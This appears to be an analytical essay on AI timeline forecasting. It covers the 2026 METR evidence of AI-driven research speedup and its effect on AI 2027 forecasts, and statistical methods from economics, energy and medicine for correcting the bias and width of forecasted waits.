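Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. METR's total was 1.9, and keeping 80% of the 0.9 above 1 gives a similar figure, 1.72. The same calculation would give 1.24 if the total were 1.3, and 2.6 if it were 3.

The authors estimate that an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 is five months ahead of AI 2027. In August, they had put the chance of this at less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three. METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either, according to thezvi, a blogger who reviewed the report.

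Kokotajlo and his coauthors now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define its arrival roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to many definitions of AGI, will arrive before 2028.

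Their methods give these dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the shares of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the software speedup gained per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
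| Keep only model runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

None of these methods scales AI 2027's timeline by a pace multiplier. The authors say METR's report was the most important single reason they changed their minds. The report gave them new evidence about a mechanism, AI speeding up its own development, whereas scaling uses only the gap between earlier predictions and results.

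The February 2027 date comes from the same model that gave the speedup such a low probability. Selecting the few runs that match the speedup makes sense if the model is sound and an unlikely event occurred. But the speedup may also mean that the model is wrong, and then those runs are a poor guide to what happens next. The authors looked for such faults but reached no strong conclusions. When they also required runs to show a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because AI's contribution was growing more slowly at that point than in most of the selected runs.

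Other forecasters moved less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and argues that many people who changed their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier.

### When the pace changes

A constant multiplier works if everything in the scenario is delayed by the same proportion, including any acceleration of progress. The November evidence suggests that this has not happened.

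If the scenario reaches a 1.7-fold speedup five months after November 2026, the predicted wait from publication was 24 months and the actual wait was 19. That gives a pace multiplier of 1.26 for this indicator, compared with about 0.75 for the August grading as a whole. Applying 1.26 to the scenario would put the start of the takeoff in August 2026. However, Anthropic told METR that AI was still speeding up research mainly by assisting people, so the speedup was early but full automation had not arrived.

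A multiplier measured over the whole period also reacts slowly to a change in pace. Suppose that progress ran at 75% of the scenario's pace for the 19 months to November 2026, covering about 14 months of the scenario and leaving almost seven until the takeoff. At an unchanged pace, the rest would take nine more months, and the takeoff would start in August 2027. If the pace doubled in November, the rest would take four and a half months, and the takeoff would start in March. The average pace since April 2025 would still be only 89% by the takeoff, so a forecaster using that average would have kept predicting too late a date.

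The scaled scenario may still prove accurate. At 75%, the takeoff is under way in the second half of 2027, which is consistent with the authors' new forecast of a superhuman AI researcher that year. But neither forecast has resolved yet, so their agreement is weak evidence for either, particularly since the same people made both.

### Benchmarks and real work

Naam's objection that AI's use inside OpenAI and Google falls well short of AI 2027 affects which indicators to use. If he is right, an average that includes benchmark scores and data centres overstates how fast AI is taking on research, the part of the scenario that matters most. Second Thoughts similarly complains that the February grading's headline figure was 65% even though the software speedup was only 17% of the predicted level. The AI Futures Project replied that the revenue of leading AI companies, another sign of practical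 usefulness, had since risen above the scenario's prediction.

METR's report doesn't refute Naam, because its index also consists largely of tasks with clear goals and checkable results, and the two studied different companies. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on such tasks while AI at OpenAI and Google still does poorly at longer, messier research.

METR and Naam disagree more directly about what AI contributes to research. If METR is right that AI causes most of Anthropic's acceleration, AI is already useful in real research, even if it can complete only short pieces of it without help. Naam's data measure the length of the tasks AI completes, and many short tasks could add up to a large speedup. But AI 2027's forecast requires AI to take over whole research projects, and the gap Naam measured at OpenAI was still widening in the months to October 2026. Over roughly the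 same months, METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising faster than before, so a single pace multiplier could not fit both trends.

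## Regressing outcomes on forecasts

Regressing outcomes on forecasts lets the correction depend on the length of the predicted wait, whereas a single ratio corrects all waits by the same proportion. The errors collected so far suggest that using the same proportion may be wrong. The AI Digest survey's one-year benchmark forecasts had a median wait ratio of 0.94, while the researchers' 29-year forecast for a long-standing mathematical problem has a ratio of 0.06 if the proof stands.

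### The method in economics

Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, compared business forecasts of the American economy with the results and fitted a line:

outcome = a + b × forecast + error

A forecast is unbiased if its errors average zero, and efficient if its errors are unrelated to the size of the forecast. In a regression of outcomes on forecasts, an efficient forecast has a slope b of 1. If it is also unbiased, the intercept a is 0. The two conditions are tested together before each is tested separately.

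Forecasters can also use the fitted line to correct new forecasts. One set of forecasts of consumer spending for 1953–63 averaged $287.6 billion a year, but actual spending averaged $296.4 billion. The line had a = 28.8 and b = 0.931, which turns the average forecast into 28.8 + 0.931 × 287.6 ≈ 296.6. Correcting every forecast this way would have cut the mean square error from 101 to 12. This probably overstates how much the method would improve new forecasts, because the line was fitted to the same eleven years.

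The mean square error has three parts:

(average error)² + (1 − b)² × variance of the forecasts + residual variance

Shifting all the forecasts by a constant removes the average error, and changing the slope removes the middle term. No straight-line correction can remove the residual variance, which comes from things the forecaster put in the wrong order or couldn't foresee. Residual variance made up more than half of the error in six of the nine sets of forecasts of annual levels. All nine slopes were below 1, ranging from 0.61 to 0.97.

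Forecasts can be right on average and still have the wrong slope. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) explains that a = 0 and b = 1 together are sufficient for an unbiased forecast but not necessary. If low forecasts are too low and high ones too high, the errors can cancel. A simpler test, of whether the errors average zero, uses the same regression with b fixed at 1.

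### The regression in log waits

For AI forecasts, the natural version uses the logarithms of the waits:

ln(actual wait) = a + b × ln(predicted wait) + error

If we fix b at 1, the best estimate of a is the average logarithm of the wait ratios. The corrected wait is then e^a times the predicted wait, which is exactly ratio scaling with r = e^a. With any other slope, the typical wait ratio depends on the forecast:

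wait ratio = e^a × (predicted wait)^(b − 1)

A slope below 1 means that forecasters overstate long waits more than short ones, relative to their length. With invented values of a = 0.3 and b = 0.7, the corrections are:

| Predicted wait in years | Corrected wait | Wait ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 0.68 |
| 30 | 14.6 | 0.49 |

The same rule lengthens a one-year forecast and halves a thirty-year one.

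Applying the regression line to a forecast's 10% and 90% points, as in the opening example, multiplies the spread σ by b, which narrows the range when b is below 1. The regression doesn't justify that extra confidence. A more cautious approach is to correct only the median and base the width of the range on the errors around the line.

Most published AI forecasts are medians, while ordinary regression estimates averages. This makes little difference if the errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. If they aren't, a regression that estimates medians or other percentiles is safer. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (2023) studies one, along with an "augmented" version that adds another variable to check whether forecasters overlooked useful information.

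The type of task would be an obvious variable to add for AI. Levermore judged that AI had progressed faster in text generation and coding than the 2016 researchers expected, and more slowly in game playing and robotics. A single line fitted to all 32 tasks would miss this difference, but a separate line for each type would be based on only a few tasks.

### Noise, shared causes and open questions

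Regression assumes that we know the forecasts exactly, and noise in them flattens the slope. Suppose two tasks are equally hard, but one gets a forecast of 5 years and the other 15 because different people happened to answer. Their actual waits will be similar, so the line between them will be nearly flat. In general,

fitted slope = true slope × (variance without noise / variance with noise)

The logarithms of the 32 median forecasts have a standard deviation of about 0.60. If part of that spread is noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, a true slope of 1 will appear as 0.75, or as 0.56 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4.

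Noise of this size is plausible. For writing a bestselling novel, Levermore's table gives the 2016 researchers' median as 30 years, or 2046, while *Forecasting AI Progress* gives 2059 for the same survey. The logarithms of the two waits differ by 0.36. The researchers surveyed in 2019 said 2034, although some of that change may reflect real advances in language models. In the same survey, people given fixed probabilities predicted waits for human-level machine intelligence 57% shorter than people given fixed years did. When the study recontacted 49 of the 2016 respondents, their combined median for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that could be due to chance.

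Forecasters can also start from outdated information. Mincer and Zarnowitz found that errors in the starting figures tended to flatten the slope in a regression of actual changes on predicted changes. The superforecasters who overlooked Google's Minerva result in 2022 made a similar mistake.

If the new forecast is as noisy as the old ones, the flattened slope needs no adjustment, because an unusually long forecast is partly noise and the flatter line allows for that. But an average over thousands of researchers contains less random noise than a task forecast from a small subset of respondents, so the flattened slope would correct it too much. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of the question's wording, however.

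A single AI model can also flatten the slope by reaching several predicted milestones at once. Minerva passed three predicted levels on the MATH benchmark at the same time, so the actual wait was the same for all three and a regression on them has a slope of zero. ChatGPT had much the same effect on five of the 2016 tasks, whose median forecasts ranged from 5 to 10 years. Treating one model's results as separate outcomes makes a flat slope look better supported than it is.

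Dropping the open questions flattens the slope further, because a long forecast can have resolved by now only if the event came early. Suppose forecasters are unbiased at every distance, with a true slope of 1 and σ = 0.6, and a researcher collects the results after ten years:

| Predicted wait in years | Share resolved | Typical actual wait among those resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 4.3 |
| 10 | 50% | 6.2 |
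| 20 | 12% | 7.4 |
| 40 | 1% | 8.2 |

If there were equal numbers of forecasts at each distance, a regression on the resolved ones would give a slope of about 0.4. A reader who relied on that slope would wrongly conclude that forecasters exaggerate long waits, and would correct distant forecasts to dates that are much too early.

### Extrapolating to an AGI wait

Even a perfectly recorded set of outcomes says little about waits far outside its range. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, a page of statistics course notes, gives the standard error for a new prediction as

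s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Sxx)

Here s is the spread of the errors around the line and n is the number of past cases. For log waits, x₀ is the logarithm of the new predicted wait, x̄ is the average logarithm of the old predicted waits, and Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the old logarithms from x̄. The 1 under the root accounts for the new event's unpredictability, and 1/n accounts for uncertainty about the height of the line. The last term accounts for uncertainty about the line's slope, and it grows with the square of the distance between x₀ and x̄.

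The ten tasks that Levermore counted as reached had median forecasts between 3 and 10 years. If a regression used only these tasks, n would be 10, x̄ would be 1.96 (about 7.1 years) and Sxx would be 1.90. To get an 80% range, we multiply the standard error by 1.40, the value for ten cases and two estimated parameters, and convert back from logarithms. With s = 0.6, this gives:

| New predicted wait in years | Last term | Value of the root | 80% range: multiply and divide by |
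|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | 0 | 1.05 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 1.08 | 2.5 |
| 17 | 0.40 | 1.22 | 2.8 |
| 30 | 1.09 | 1.48 | 3.5 |
| 45 | 1.79 | 1.70 | 4.2 |

The extrapolation widens the range only moderately for a 17-year forecast. For the 45-year forecast that the researchers gave for high-level machine intelligence in 2016, it adds more variance than the event's own unpredictability does.

The formula still makes the range too narrow. It treats the ten tasks as independent, and it assumes that the same straight line continues beyond ten years, which none of these tasks can test. It also uses the same s for every length of wait. Because the scale is logarithmic, the error in years already grows in proportion to the wait, but the real error could grow faster.

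### A misleading fit to the 32 tasks

The 2016 survey shows how badly a simple regression can go wrong. The table groups the 32 tasks by their median forecast and counts how many Levermore judged, in February 2023, to have been reached. He treated that date as 5.5 years after the survey. The last column shows how many would have been reached on average if the medians were right and σ was 0.6.

| Median forecast | Tasks | Reached | Expected |
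|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5.5 years | 8 | 4 | 4.9 |
| 6 to 8.5 years | 5 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 years | 15 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 20 years or more | 4 | 0 | less than 0.1 |

We don't have an actual wait for each task here, only a yes or no. But the share of a group that AI had reached implies a median wait for the group:

implied wait = 5.5 × e^(−zσ)

where z is again the point on the bell curve with that share below it. Half of the tasks with the shortest forecasts had been reached, so z is 0 and the implied wait is 5.5 years. For the ten-year tasks the share was 40%, z is −0.25 and the implied wait is 6.4 years.

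The shortest forecasts had a geometric mean of 4.56 years. The slope between the two groups is therefore

b = ln(6.4 / 5.5) / ln(10 / 4.56) ≈ 0.19

With σ = 0.54, the spread in one of the survey's most common answers, it is 0.17. Either way, the researchers' predicted waits seem to have been almost unrelated to the actual ones.

This line shortens the December 2024 survey's forecast for high-level machine intelligence from 17 years to 7, which would move the date from 2042 to about 2032. It also shortens a forecast of 100 years to 10, a sign that something is wrong with the correction.

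Part of the problem is that Levermore's verdicts all record whether tasks had been reached by the same day. If 30% to 70% of a group's tasks had been reached by then, its implied wait is between 4.0 and 7.5 years, whatever the forecasters predicted. Both groups in the calculation fall in that range, so the line through them had to be fairly flat.

The calculation also omits nine tasks. When AI has reached none of a group's tasks, z is minus infinity and the implied wait is infinite, so the group can't be plotted. The nine include all four tasks with forecasts of 20 years or more, which would be the most informative about long waits. If the fitted line were right, AI should have reached about three of the nine by February 2023. Assuming the tasks are independent, the chance of reaching none would be less than 2%.

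If we accept Alexander's verdict on the high-school essay, one of the nine tasks, the implied wait for the 6-to-8.5-year group becomes 9.1 years, longer than the 6.4 years for the ten-year tasks. Changing that one verdict is enough to produce a pattern that a straight line fits poorly.

The ten-year tasks are still surprising. If the forecasts were right, the chance of six or more of the fifteen being reached would be only about 2%, again assuming independence. Language models account for several of the six, so the outcomes weren't independent and the true probability is higher. People also probably gave ten years, a round number, for tasks they considered quite different in difficulty.

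### What all 32 verdicts can show

A better fit uses every task. For a task that AI had reached by time c, the likelihood contains the probability of a wait shorter than c:

Φ((ln c − a − b × ln m) / σ)

where m is the median forecast. For a task still open, it contains 1 minus that probability. We then choose the a and b that make the 32 verdicts most likely. Holding σ at 0.6 gives a slope of 0.46, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.1 to 1.0. The data are therefore consistent with forecasts that say nothing about which tasks come first (b = 0) and with forecasts that need only scaling (b = 1).

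The choice of σ matters just as much. In this regression, σ is the spread of actual waits around the line, which includes the researchers' mistakes about individual tasks. It could easily be larger than the 0.6 implied by their own stated uncertainty. The best fits for three values are:

| Assumed σ | Slope b | Corrected wait for a 17-year forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 10 years |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 15 years |
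| 1.3 | 0.99 | 21 years |

For each task, all three lines give the same probability that it had been reached by February 2023. We therefore can't use verdicts from that day to determine which line is right, although one would move an AGI date seven years earlier and another four years later.

This is a general weakness of yes-or-no data. *Ordinal regression models*, a set of statistics slides, points out that logistic regression, the most common method for such data, has to fix the variance of the errors at 3.29 to estimate the slopes, so any single slope that software reports depends on an assumed spread.

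Checking outcomes on several days makes it possible to estimate how widely the waiting times are spread. *Correspondences between Regression Models for Complex Binary Outcomes* (Jewell, 2005) describes how a model of waiting times becomes a yes-or-no regression when someone observes each case only once. In one common version, elapsed time affects only the intercept, which rises with the logarithm of the time. A single day gives only one value of the intercept, so observations on different days are needed to show how fast it rises, and therefore how widely the waits are spread.

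Medical researchers often have the more useful kind of data. In *Investigating symptom duration using current status data* (2024), each participant reported only once whether their symptoms had ended, but the reports came between 28 and 257 days after a positive test. Economists get the same benefit by varying a price. *Efficient estimation methods for closed-ended contingent valuation surveys* analyses surveys that ask people whether they would accept a stated amount for the use of a resource. The amount differs between people, so the method can estimate the slope and the spread of the errors separately.

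### A survival regression with a prior

The best available estimate would come from a survival regression, which fits the line to exact dates and open questions together, as the earlier correction for early resolution did for a single ratio. A researcher would:

1. Find the date on which AI first reached each of the 32 tasks, and the last date on which the others were known to be open.
2. If a task's date is unknown, use the probability that it was reached between two checks.
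3. Put a prior, a distribution of plausible values chosen before seeing the data, on a, b and σ.

*Efficient Inference for Time-to-Event Outcomes by Integrating Right-Censored and Current Status Data* (2025) develops a method for combining these kinds of records. It notes that when each item is checked once, the data can identify the chance that an event has not happened by a given time only if that time falls within the range of the check times. A new check of all 32 AI tasks would therefore be more useful than further debate about the 2023 verdicts.

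A sensible prior for the slope would be centred on 1, the slope competent forecasts should have. If the prior has a standard deviation of 0.3 and σ is held at 0.6, the slope from the 32 verdicts rises from 0.46 to about 0.7, and a 17-year forecast becomes about 12 years. The prior and the data have almost equal influence on that result.

With exact dates, the regression could estimate the spread of waits and the typical error for forecasts of about 3 to 10 years. It could also give a rough slope within that range, but the uncertainty would be wider than the standard formula gives, because a few language models account for many of the arrivals.

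The regression could provide very little evidence about longer forecasts. If the slope b is 1 and the forecasts are right, there was a 98% chance that none of the four longest-range tasks would be reached by February 2023. With the fitted slope of 0.46, the chance was 74%. The fact that none were reached therefore barely favours a slope of 1 over 0.46. If mathematicians accept that AI has since proved publishable theorems, a task forecast to take 50 years, that single early result would lower the slope sharply. Corrections to AGI forecasts would then depend largely on progress in mathematics.

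## Prediction intervals built from past errors

Regression couldn't determine how much to correct long AI forecasts, because almost none of them have resolved. The reader can still use past errors for a simpler task, setting the width of an empirical prediction interval around a new forecast. The method can also shift the forecast's median, depending on how the reader measures the errors.

### The Williams–Goodman method

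Forecasters often calculate their ranges from a statistical model's formulas, which assume that the model is correct. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* tested this practice on 1,001 data series. The share of observations that fell outside the ranges was close to what theory predicts on the data used to fit the models, but much higher on new data.

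Williams and Goodman proposed an alternative in 1971, which works as follows:

1. Go back to an early date and make a forecast from the data available then.
2. Compare the forecast with the outcome and record the error.
3. Move forward one period and repeat until the data run out.
4. Sort the errors made at the same horizon, meaning the same length of time between forecast and outcome.
5. Add the 10th and 90th percentiles of those errors to the new forecast to get an 80% interval.

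This was slow work in 1971. Gardner (1988) called the procedure tedious and could find no reported applications since its publication.

The method also suits forecasts based on judgement. Lee and Scholtes (2013) prove in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited* that with enough data the intervals have the right coverage on average, even if the forecasts are biased. The main condition is that the process being forecast is stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time.

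They also simulated shorter records of 120 observations. In one experiment, they added a constant bias of one standard deviation of the random variation to a suitable model's forecasts. One period ahead, 80% intervals from the model's formulas contained only 59% of outcomes, while intervals from past errors contained 78–79%. Ten periods ahead, the figures were 69% and 74–75%.

The proof also assumes that each forecast uses a fixed amount of recent data. If forecasters keep learning from a growing record, their errors shrink over time, and the old errors are too large to represent the new ones. AI forecasters presumably do learn, so their old errors may also be too large.

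For AI dates, the reader can skip the first three steps and use forecasts that people actually made. It also makes sense to record each error as the ratio of the actual wait to the predicted wait, rather than in years, and to multiply the new forecast's wait by these ratios.

### Signed and absolute errors

Correcting a forecast with signed errors can move its median, because signed errors show whether past events came earlier or later than predicted. Absolute errors show only the size of each miss, so correcting with them leaves the median unchanged.

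Suppose nine past forecasts have wait ratios of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.8, and a new forecast has a median wait of 15 years. With nine ratios, multiplying the 15 years by the lowest and highest gives an 80% interval of 4.5 to 27 years. Multiplying by the middle ratio, 0.8, moves the median to 12 years.

For absolute errors, an event that takes half the predicted time counts the same as one that takes double. The second-largest of the nine errors, a factor of 2, then sets the 80% interval. Dividing and multiplying the predicted 15-year wait by 2 gives an interval of 7.5 to 30 years, and the median stays at 15.

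A compromise is to divide all nine ratios by 0.8 before using them. This removes the shift but keeps the lopsided shape of the errors.

| Errors used | 80% interval in years | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 4.5 to 27 | 12 |
| Absolute | 7.5 to 30 | 15 |
| Signed, after removing the shift | 5.6 to 34 | 15 |

If the forecaster's own distribution is lognormal with σ = 0.8, its 80% range is 5.4 to 42 years, which is proportionally wider than all three of these intervals. Correcting for past errors can therefore narrow a forecast as well as widen it. Narrowing it would be a mistake if the past events were easier to foresee than AGI.

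In *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2025) build intervals around the International Monetary Fund's forecasts of growth and inflation, and they recommend ignoring the direction of errors when the sample is small. With few signed errors, a 50% interval can exclude the forecast it is built around. For example, if eight of nine AI events had come early, the middle half of the ratios could all be below 1, and the interval would end before the forecaster's median date.

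Using absolute errors avoids this by treating early and late misses as equally likely. If AI forecasts are biased towards late dates, an interval built this way can still contain the right share of outcomes overall, but more outcomes will fall before the interval than after it.

*Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues, 2026) compared signed and absolute errors on 14,407 monthly data series, using three forecasting models and two ways of collecting errors. Signed errors did better in three of the six comparisons and absolute errors in the other three, and their improvements never differed by much more than half a percentage point. The models had little consistent bias to correct, so the choice probably matters more for AI forecasts.

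### Energy projections

The most relevant test for long forecasts comes from energy. Each year, the US Energy Information Administration publishes projections of prices, production and consumption for decades ahead. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) used errors from 1985 to 2002 to build distributions around later projections of 18 quantities, then checked those distributions against outcomes up to 2015.

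They scored each distribution with the continuous ranked probability score, which rewards forecasts for being both well calibrated and sharp. The table shows how many quantities each method forecast best:

| Distribution around the projection | Quantities |
|---|---|
| Bell curve with the spread of past errors, not shifted | 9 |
| Past signed errors, after removing the shift | 4 |
| Bell curve based on how much the quantity itself had varied | 3 |
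| Past signed errors, including the shift | 2 |

Shifting the projections by the median past error made them less accurate for most quantities, except coal production and residential energy use. An agency can correct a bias after noticing it, or conditions can change so that the old bias no longer applies.

This is a reason to be cautious about scaling AGI dates by past wait ratios, but it isn't conclusive, because the test covers only about a decade in which several energy trends changed direction. Assuming no change from the latest value beat the agency's projections for 10 of the 18 quantities, so almost any correction learned from earlier trends would have done poorly.

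The evidence for correcting the width is stronger. The agency also publishes high and low scenarios, but only 14% of outcomes fell between them. For every quantity, the best distribution based on past data did significantly better than the scenarios. The agency doesn't present its scenarios as probability ranges, but readers can easily take them that way.

### Central banks and growth forecasts

The US Federal Reserve publishes past errors alongside its economic projections. Reifschneider and Tulip explain the method in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (2017). The bank takes forecasts from six sources over the previous 20 years and calculates their root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error. About 70% of outcomes should fall within one root mean squared error of a new forecast.

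On the nine invented wait ratios, this method gives an error of 0.56 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of 1.75. The 70% range for the 15-year forecast would be about 9 to 26 years.

The Federal Reserve can pool its sources' errors because the sources have been about equally accurate. AI forecasters have differed more in accuracy, so a pooled error might describe none of them well. Reifschneider and Tulip also find that the estimated uncertainty depends on the years in the sample. A longer record includes more rare shocks, but also more years when the economy may have behaved differently.

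The bank asks its policymakers to judge whether uncertainty is higher or lower than the historical average. In well over half of the projections since late 2007, most policymakers said it was higher. An AI timeline forecaster could likewise use past errors as a benchmark and explain any departure from it.

*Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (Krüger and Plett, 2024) addresses another problem that AI forecasts share, which is that few past errors have exactly the same horizon as a new forecast. Economists forecast a given year's growth many times as the year approaches, so the horizons vary widely. The German data contain 1,307 forecasts at 525 different horizons, or about 2.5 per horizon. Krüger and Plett therefore fit a smooth curve that uses errors from neighbouring horizons.

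An 80% interval built from past errors extends about 0.35 percentage points on each side of a mid-September forecast for the current year's growth and 2 points for the next year's. In American data, this method clearly beat the ranges that professional economists gave for their own forecasts.

The 1,307 German forecasts cover only about 32 years of growth. Errors in forecasts for the same year tend to go in the same direction, because a surprise recession makes every forecast for that year too high. Repeated forecasts of one AI milestone have the same weakness, since a hundred wrong forecasts of the Olympiad gold medal still concern only one outcome.

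The smooth curve can fill in gaps between horizons, but extending it to the length of an AGI forecast requires an assumption about how errors grow with the horizon.

### Errors from fitting and errors from forecasting

A reader could fit a trend to past data and measure how far the data lie from it, instead of collecting past forecasts. These in-sample errors are quick to calculate, but they are usually smaller than errors on new data because the trend was fitted to the same data used to measure them. Out-of-sample errors come from forecasts made before the outcome was known.

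Zaborowski and colleagues found that in-sample errors worked better than out-of-sample errors in 11 of 12 combinations of forecasting model and correction method. Both kinds improved on the models' standard ranges, by up to 4.6%, when averaged over horizons of one to 12 months.

This result doesn't justify using the scatter around an AI trend line as the error of an AGI forecast. The study used in-sample errors mainly for the shape of the distribution, then widened the distribution using each model's estimate of forecast uncertainty. Every series had 27 years of monthly data, while most AI benchmarks have only a handful of years. A forecast based on judgement has no in-sample errors, since nobody fitted a formula to produce it.

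### Heavy tails

Past errors may also be too few to include a very large one. A bell curve with the right spread can still make extreme errors look much rarer than they are.

*Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data* (Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues, 1994) found this in projections for more than 170 parts of the American energy sector. Triangular distributions did even worse, because they give no probability to outcomes outside their range.

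Shlyakhter (1994) suggests a correction with a single parameter, u, in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*. It assumes that the true standard deviation is t times the stated one, where t is at least 1 and varies randomly from case to case. If u is 0, t is always 1 and the errors follow a bell curve. As u grows, forecasters more often understate their uncertainty by a large factor, and extreme errors become more common.

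Shlyakhter estimates that u is about 1 for measurements of physical constants and about 3 for population and energy projections. The population data are United Nations projections from 1972 for 133 countries, which he compared with results for 1985. The model implies the following coverage for a forecaster's stated ranges:

| u | Coverage of a stated 80% range | Coverage of a stated 95% range |
|---|---|---|
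| 0 | 80% | 95% |
| 1 | 56% | 74% |
| 3 | 37% | 52% |

The energy data may understate overconfidence, because Shlyakhter left out about a quarter of the cases. In those cases, the outcome was more than 100 stated standard deviations from the projection, which uncertainty about the model's inputs could not explain. But to convert high and low scenarios into standard deviations, he had to assume that they were meant to contain 68% of outcomes. If the agency meant them to contain a smaller share, its forecasters were less overconfident than u = 3 suggests.

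For an AGI forecast with a 15-year median and σ = 0.8, correcting the 80% range with u = 1 would widen it from 5.4 to 42 years to about 2.4 to 92 years. With u = 3, the range would be six months to about 450 years. An interval this wide is useless, and it probably overcorrects, because the energy scenarios had very narrow ranges, while most AGI forecasts already include a lot of uncertainty.

Forecasters also may not become less overconfident with practice. Shlyakhter found that the errors in successive measurements of the neutron's lifetime shrank over the years, but the stated uncertainties shrank in proportion. AI forecasters could likewise become more accurate and still give ranges that are too narrow.

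### How many errors an interval needs

Having few past errors limits how much coverage their range can provide. This limit assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new error comes from the same pool as the old ones. *pintervals* (Randahl, Hjort and Williams, 2026) explains that the new error is then equally likely to take any rank among all the errors, old and new.

With n past errors there are n + 1 possible places for the new one. It is smaller than all the others with probability 1/(n + 1), and larger than all the others with the same probability. The chance that it falls between the smallest and largest past errors is therefore

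1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

Nine past errors give a coverage of 8/10, which is why the lowest and highest of the nine ratios formed an 80% interval. For a 90% interval, we need 19 past errors.

Absolute errors need fewer cases because only one end of the ranking matters. The new error exceeds the largest past one with probability 1/(n + 1), so coverage is n/(n + 1):

| Coverage | Signed errors needed | Absolute errors needed |
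|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 1 |
| 80% | 9 | 4 |
| 90% | 19 | 9 |
| 95% | 39 | 19 |

With only nine signed errors, no formula can give a 95% prediction interval without a further assumption about the tails, such as that the errors follow a bell curve.

The 80% is also an average over all the sets of nine errors that could have occurred. Some sets are tightly bunched, and their range covers much less. If the errors are independent, true coverage is below 70% for about one set in five and above 90% for a slightly larger share. The reader can't tell from the nine errors alone whether their range has high or low coverage.

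Shared causes lower the coverage further. Suppose nine errors come from three AI models, and the three errors from each model are identical. The reader then has only three distinct errors, and their range covers an error from a fourth model only half of the time. Many of the roughly twenty AI wait ratios collected earlier share a cause, and several are only upper or lower limits, so they support a 90% interval less well than their number suggests.

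If the slowest of nine events still hasn't happened, its wait ratio has no known upper limit, so the interval has no upper end either.

### Remapping a whole distribution

An interval built from the medians of past forecasts does not account for how uncertain each forecaster claimed to be. If forecasters gave full distributions, the reader can instead record the probability each one assigned to the event happening by the time it did. A value of 0.1 means the event came early in the forecaster's distribution, and 0.9 means it came late.

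Evenly spread values again indicate good calibration, and values bunched at one end indicate bias. Values pile up at both ends if the ranges are too narrow and in the middle if the ranges are too wide.

To correct a new forecast, let F(t) be the probability it gives to arrival within t years, and let G(p) be the share of past values at or below p. The corrected probability is

F*(t) = G(F(t))

Rumack and colleagues applied this rule to influenza forecasts. It follows from exchangeability, because the event will happen within t years exactly when its own value is F(t) or less, and we can estimate from past values how often that happens.

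Suppose the nine past values are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. By the ranking argument, a new value falls below the smallest of them with probability 10%, below the fifth with probability 50% and below the largest with probability 90%. The corrected median is therefore the forecaster's original 30% point. For the forecast with a 15-year median and σ = 0.8, this gives:

| | 10% point | Median | 90% point |
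|---|---|---|---|
| Original wait in years | 5.4 | 15 | 42 |
| Point in the original distribution that replaces it | 5% | 30% | 90% |
| Corrected wait in years | 4.0 | 9.9 | 42 |

The median moves five years earlier and the late tail stays where it was, a result that neither scaling nor widening could produce.

Remapping also lets the reader combine forecasts with different horizons. A two-year miss counts as large if the forecaster gave a narrow range and small if the range was wide. But this works only if forecasters judge the difficulty of short and long forecasts equally well.

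Nine values don't determine the full distribution. They place 10% of the probability before the 4.0-year point, for example, but not how it is spread over those years, so the corrected chance of AGI within two years depends on an assumption. Giving equal weight to the original and remapped probabilities, a simple form of shrinkage, would put the median at about 12 years instead of 9.9.

The larger obstacle is that few people publish full distributions for AI events. Prieto calculated percentiles of this kind for the Metaculus tournament, but they come from level forecasts with short horizons. A high percentile means faster progress than expected in a level forecast but slower progress in a date forecast, so a reader would have to subtract Prieto's values from 1 before combining them with values from date forecasts.

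### Widening a 15-year forecast

If the only fault is overconfidence, the correction leaves the median alone and raises σ. For the forecast with a 15-year median, raising σ from 0.8 to 1.2 has these effects:

| Chance of AGI within | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| 5 years | 8% | 18% |
| 10 years | 31% | 37% |
| 15 years | 50% | 50% |
| 20 years | 64% | 59% |
| 30 years | 81% | 72% |

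Widening the distribution raises the chance of arrival by any date before the median and lowers the chance of arrival by any date after it. In the lognormal formula, Φ((ln t − ln m) / σ), a larger σ brings the number inside Φ closer to zero, which brings the probability closer to 50%.

The largest gain is almost 10 percentage points, at a little under six years. The gain shrinks closer to the median because widening also takes probability from the middle of the distribution. For example, the chance that AGI arrives between 10 and 15 years from now falls from 19% to 13%, while the chance that it takes more than 30 years rises from 19% to 28%.

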